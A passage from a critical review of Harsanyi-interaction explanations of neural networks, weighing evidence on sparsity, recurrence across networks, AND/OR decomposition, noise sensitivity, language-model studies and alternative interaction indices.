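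Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, compared several explanation methods by how well they predict a network's outputs on masked inputs. For a five-layer network trained on census data, the error was 55.6 with Shapley values and 0.0000000000085 with Harsanyi interactions. Harsanyi interactions match these outputs exactly by construction, so the second figure is just rounding error. The comparison is also unequal, since Shapley values describe the network with only one number per input variable.

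*Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* warns that interaction effects might be "just a mathematical transformation" and proposes tests that a network could fail. A few interactions should account for nearly all of the output, the same ones should recur in other inputs and in other networks trained for the same task, and each should push the output in a consistent direction.

### How many interactions a network needs

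Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that interactions are sparse under three conditions. Sets above some size M must have no effect. The average output must rise as more variables become visible. It must also not fall too steeply when variables are hidden. If ū(m) is the average gain in output over the fully masked input with m variables visible, the last condition is

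$$\bar u(m') \ge \left(\frac{m'}{m}\right)^{p} \bar u(m) \quad \text{for } m' \le m$$

With p = 1, for example, hiding half the visible variables may cost at most half the gain.

The number of sets of a given size with an effect above a threshold τ is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{n^{\,p+\delta}}{\tau\,|\eta|}$$

Here δ is a correction term, and η is the share of the effects that remains after positive and negative ones cancel. If the effects cancel almost completely, the bound is too large to be useful.

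Ren, Gao and colleagues tested three language models on 1,000 sentences, using ten words from each as the variables. Of the 1,024 possible interactions, an average of 29 to 51, depending on the model, were more than 5% as strong as the strongest one. The theoretical bound was much looser, at 184 to 293. Between 85% and 90% of the sentences met the condition that the average output rises. The rest had more interactions, but these were still sparse.

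The measured counts are better evidence than the theorem. If v assigned independent random numbers to the sets, roughly two-thirds of the interactions would pass the same threshold, so finding only 29 to 51 that pass is informative. The theorem's first condition excludes very little in this test, because M was 9 and only the full set of ten words is larger.

The assumption that large sets have no effect is compatible with the strong high-order interactions that Deng and colleagues found in ordinary networks, because small sets can produce those interactions.

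However, sparsity is not enough to identify concepts. A linear score has at most one interaction per variable, so it is sparser than almost any deep network. Sparsity also does not indicate robustness. In the earlier comparison, the product of 12 variables and the minimum each have a single Harsanyi interaction, although the product is more fragile.

### The same interactions in other inputs and networks

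*Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* tested networks for tabular data, images and three-dimensional objects. Each input had about 20 to 80 interactions above the 5% threshold. For a given class, a list of 30 to 100 sets usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the strong interactions found in individual inputs. The effect of a set usually had the same sign in more than 80% of the inputs where it was strong.

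The overlap between networks was also high. Between 50% and 95% of the strong interactions in one network were also strong in another trained for the same task, and the overlap was highest for the strongest interactions. Sets drawn at random usually overlapped by less than 5%.

Random sets are a weak comparison if strong interactions tend to involve few variables. With ten variables, 175 of the 1,024 possible sets contain one, two or three variables. If two networks each picked 50 of those 175 at random, they would share about 29% of their picks on average, even if they had learned no concepts in common. A control that matched the sizes of the sets would show how much of the overlap is due to specific combinations of variables.

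The cases where recurrence fails are more persuasive. When some training labels were random, the lists covered fewer of the strong interactions and the signs became less consistent. Noisy inputs had the same effect. In another experiment, all the birds were blue and all the backgrounds red, so colour alone distinguished them. Networks trained on these images had only weak interactions between patches. Reconstruction stayed exact in all these cases, so recurrence reveals something about training that reconstruction cannot.

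Adversarial training seems to make the same interactions more likely to recur across separately trained networks. Ren, Li and colleagues trained pairs of five-layer networks from different random weights and measured how similar the strengths of all their interactions were, with 1 meaning identical.

| Dataset | Two normally trained networks | Two adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Television news | 0.37 | 0.50 |
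| Census | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Bike sharing | 0.38 | 0.63 |

On the television data, adversarially trained networks also needed fewer interactions to explain the same share of the output. The linear game suggests a reason for the greater similarity. Its equilibrium classifier is unique, so any two learners that reach it have the same interactions, all single-variable effects. An attacker that makes many features useless may similarly leave deep networks with fewer ways to solve a task. However, the comparison ignores signs. It also includes single-variable effects, so the greater similarity may not come from joint effects.

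### Separating AND from OR

A Harsanyi interaction describes an AND relationship, because it appears only when every variable in the set is visible. Some effects work like OR, as when either "boring" or "disappointing" may be enough to lower a film review's score. With AND interactions alone, each word gets a negative effect and the pair gets a positive one to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Describing this effect for k interchangeable words takes 2ᵏ − 1 AND interactions, but only one OR interaction.

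Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, use both kinds. They split each output into two parts:

$$v_{\text{and}}(T) = \tfrac{1}{2}v(T) + \gamma_T, \qquad v_{\text{or}}(T) = \tfrac{1}{2}v(T) - \gamma_T$$

AND interactions explain one part of the network's output, and OR interactions explain the other. The reconstruction is exact for any choice of the numbers γ that set this split, so an exact reconstruction is not evidence that a particular choice is right. Researchers usually choose the γ that minimize the total strength of all interactions, and *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) still does this. Some of the sparsity therefore comes from the fitting procedure.

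The procedure can also produce different results for the same network. Chen, Lou and colleagues applied it twice to one BERT language model and one sentence, starting from different values of γ. The two lists of the 100 strongest interactions had only 21% in common. This is a serious problem for the claim that the lists show what the network has learned.

To address this, Chen, Lou and colleagues analyse several networks together. For each set of variables, their new loss mainly penalises the largest effect across the networks, so giving the other networks a similar effect adds little to the loss. This produces more shared interactions, which they consider more faithful. But because the method rewards sharing, its results are not independent evidence that the networks share interactions. Checking the shared interactions against a network left out of the fitting would be more convincing.

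### Noise, Bayesian networks and overfitting

Interactions within large sets are hard to measure even without the OR problem. The Harsanyi interaction of S adds and subtracts 2^|S| outputs, so independent noise with variance σ² in each output gives the interaction a variance of 2^|S|σ². If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the interaction of a ten-variable set has a standard deviation of about 0.32. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) notes this sensitivity, and researchers usually respond by fitting and removing a small noise term.

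Noise in the input can also weaken a real effect. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts*, study networks whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. They first show that noise in the inputs and early layers of an ordinary network can closely imitate such a network. They then treat the effect of a set as a product with one factor per variable. If the effect is U without noise, the noise has standard deviation σ and masking moves each variable by τ, the variance of the effect is

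$$U^2\left[\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\right)^{|S|} - 1\right]$$

For σ/τ = 0.1, this is about 0.02U² for two variables and 0.10U² for ten, so it grows almost in proportion to the number of variables. With stronger noise, the growth becomes steeply exponential. Ren, Deng and colleagues also prove that training gives less weight to effects that noise makes unstable, assuming that different interactions vary independently.

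In their experiments, Bayesian networks had much weaker interactions among large sets than ordinary networks did. But in one comparison, adding variation to the weights of a trained ordinary network weakened these interactions without any further training. A Bayesian network's output averages the probabilities from several sampled networks, which tends to cancel effects that vary between samples. This averaging, rather than what the network learned, may therefore partly explain the weaker interactions.

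Ren, Deng and colleagues also cite the ImageNet study as evidence that complex concepts are vulnerable to attack. That study varied the size of the context, so it did not establish that large sets are vulnerable. The variance formula applies only to products, not to functions such as the minimum.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, tracked interactions during the training of image networks, with ten patches as variables, and a BERT model for film reviews. The initial random weights produced interactions mainly among medium-sized sets of variables. These disappeared early in training, leaving a distribution that declined with set size. Once the gap between training and test loss began to grow, new interactions appeared, again mostly in medium-sized sets. They conclude that interactions which generalise to new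 data weaken as set size increases, while those that do not generalise are strongest in medium-sized sets.

Pure noise would also peak near the middle. With ten variables, there are 252 sets of five but only ten single variables, and noise affects each larger set more strongly, so the total strength of noise is greatest for sets of six. Cheng and colleagues rely on a similar argument from the group's earlier work, which derived the shape by treating interactions learned during overfitting as random noise. The peak is therefore a plausible sign of overfitting, but it does not show that the network has learned particular medium-sized concepts. The same measurement could show whether robust overfitting follows this pattern.

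### Interactions in language models

In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared open language models from several families, including Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma. For each pair of models, the researchers chose a next word that both models ranked highly and measured the interactions among ten words of the prompt. Two models shared only 2 to 22 interactions, while 58 to 78 were not shared. The shared interactions tended to involve fewer words and were stronger on average. Between the more advanced models, shared interactions accounted for 61% to 77% of the score, which Lou and colleagues take as a sign that such models converge on common patterns.

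The percentage makes the models look more alike than they are because it is calculated after opposing effects cancel. Suppose shared interactions add 3 to a score, while the others add 10 and subtract 9. The net contributions are 3 and 1, so the shared interactions account for 75% of the total, even though the others are over six times as strong before cancellation. Lou and colleagues regard effects that cancel as noise, but opposing effects can matter on a masked prompt where only one is active, and an attacker might disturb one without the other.

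The choice of word also favours agreement, since both models must consider the word likely. Lou and colleagues learn the interactions as Chen, Lou and colleagues did. If they also used the loss that rewards sharing, that loss would increase the overlap. They note that the study covers single words rather than whole answers, and leaves out larger and closed models.

Researchers outside Zhang's group have made the calculations practical for longer inputs. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), an earlier framework for several interaction measures could handle only about 20 variables, while the SPEX algorithm can handle about 1,000. *SPEX* (2025) uses a sparse Fourier transform, which describes the outputs with waves over the masked inputs instead of AND relationships. *ProxySPEX* cites work showing that transformers have sparse Fourier descriptions. This finding supports the idea that a few joint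 effects explain much of the output, but not the claim that Harsanyi interactions are the right ones.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *INTER*, treat the image and the text prompt given to a vision-language model as the only two players. Their Harsanyi interaction is the part of a word's score that requires both. They find that its average absolute value is above zero in every model and conclude that the models use such interactions, but almost any model whose score is not purely additive would pass that test. Their results on yes-or-no questions are more useful. The share of correct answers rose with the strength of the interaction, and followed it more closely than it followed the effect of the image or the prompt alone.

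Dong and colleagues then gave this interaction more weight in how the models choose important words. Across six benchmarks, performance improved by an average of up to 3.4% over the best earlier method of choosing words. Interactions can therefore help control a model even when the input is divided far too coarsely to reveal individual concepts.

### Other players, masks and indices

The choice of players, like the size of an image grid, affects which interactions exist, even when the network stays the same. In the three-variable example, merging variables 1 and 2 gives a player with an effect of 3 on its own and an interaction of 3 with variable 3. The interaction of 2 between the original variables becomes part of the merged player's own effect. Merging variables 2 and 3 instead leaves variable 1 with an effect of 1 and an interaction of 5 with the new player. Several of the image experiments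 used about ten patches or hand-labelled parts as players, so their lists of "concepts" depend on those choices.

The interactions also depend on the baseline values. Ren, Li and colleagues adjusted these values slightly to make the interactions sparser, and found that the original and new sets of interactions both reproduced the same network's outputs exactly. They acknowledge that finding the best baseline is still an open problem.

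Even with the players and baselines fixed, several indices can summarise the same outputs. The Shapley interaction index shares the effect of a large set among its smaller groups. The Shapley–Taylor index does so only up to a chosen size, here two. The Fourier coefficients count a visible variable as +1 and a masked one as −1. For the three-variable example, the values are:

| Index | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |
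|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Shapley interaction | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 3 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Fourier | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Zhang's group argues that Harsanyi interactions are more basic, because the Shapley value and both Shapley indices can be calculated from them. However, *SPEX* derives the Shapley value and the Harsanyi interactions from Fourier coefficients, which would be more basic still by the same argument.

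Sparsity does not settle the choice either, because which description is sparser depends on the function. A function that is 1 only when all ten variables are visible has one Harsanyi interaction but 1,024 equal Fourier coefficients, whereas a function that depends on whether the number of visible variables is odd or even has one Fourier coefficient but a Harsanyi interaction for every set. Real networks may be more like the first function, which would be a reason to prefer AND relationships.

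Another reason to use Fourier coefficients, given in *SPEX*, is that they do not amplify small noise as Harsanyi interactions can. This advantage does not extend to the interaction among all the variables, because the two measures of it differ only by a constant factor and it is equally hard to separate from noise with either.

Ren, Li and colleagues also tested the indices on functions with known terms, such as x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆. Harsanyi interactions recovered every term, while the terms ranked highest by the Shapley interaction index had an overlap of 0.61 with the true terms. These functions are sums of AND relationships, so the test favours an index built from such relationships. For networks trained to reproduce functions with AND and OR terms, the overlaps were 0.97 and 0.98, compared with 0.87 and 0.90. This is good evidence that the method can recover such rules from a network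 that has learned them.

### From sets of inputs to activations

Even a perfect list of interactions would not determine how a network computes its outputs. In the three-variable example, one network could have a separate unit for each of the three effects. Another could calculate 2 + 3x₃, multiply it by x₂, add 1 and multiply by x₁. Here each x is 1 if the variable is visible and 0 otherwise. Both networks would give the same outputs and so the same interactions, but the second has no unit that represents the joint effect of variables 1 and 2. Research on superposition concerns this difference, because overlap between directions is a property of activations.

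Zhang's group reasonably replies that activations in separately trained networks are hard to match, whereas the networks receive the same words or image patches, so researchers can compare their interactions directly. The group also limits its claims in places. Ren, Gao and colleagues set aside "cognitive issues" and say that it is hard to call interactions the ultimate explanation of a network. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) calls the Harsanyi interaction a simplified definition of a concept in a neural network, since no definition is universally accepted.

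*HarsanyiNet* (2023) describes a network designed to link Harsanyi interactions to hidden units. The network can represent at most as many interactions as it has hidden units. This shows that a network can store interactions in its units, but not that ordinary training produces such a network.

Researchers could test whether interactions match a network's internal representations by removing one direction from a layer's activations and recalculating the interactions. If a single strong interaction disappeared and the others barely changed, that direction would be a good candidate for the interaction's internal representation. If many interactions changed a little, each would be a summary of several internal steps. Running the experiment on normally and adversarially trained networks would also show whether adversarial training makes the match closer.

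Calling these sets "concepts" also suggests that people can understand them. The papers give examples such as "raining cats and dogs", a phrase whose meaning doesn't come from its separate words. Such examples are plausible, but most of the evidence for the claim comes from measurements on networks. A direct test could follow the study of hidden units that used human judges. Researchers could show people a network's strongest interactions for several inputs, then ask them to predict how masking part of a new input would change the network's answer. If people can understand the interactions, those who saw the real ones should do better than those who saw equally strong interactions from a network trained on random labels.
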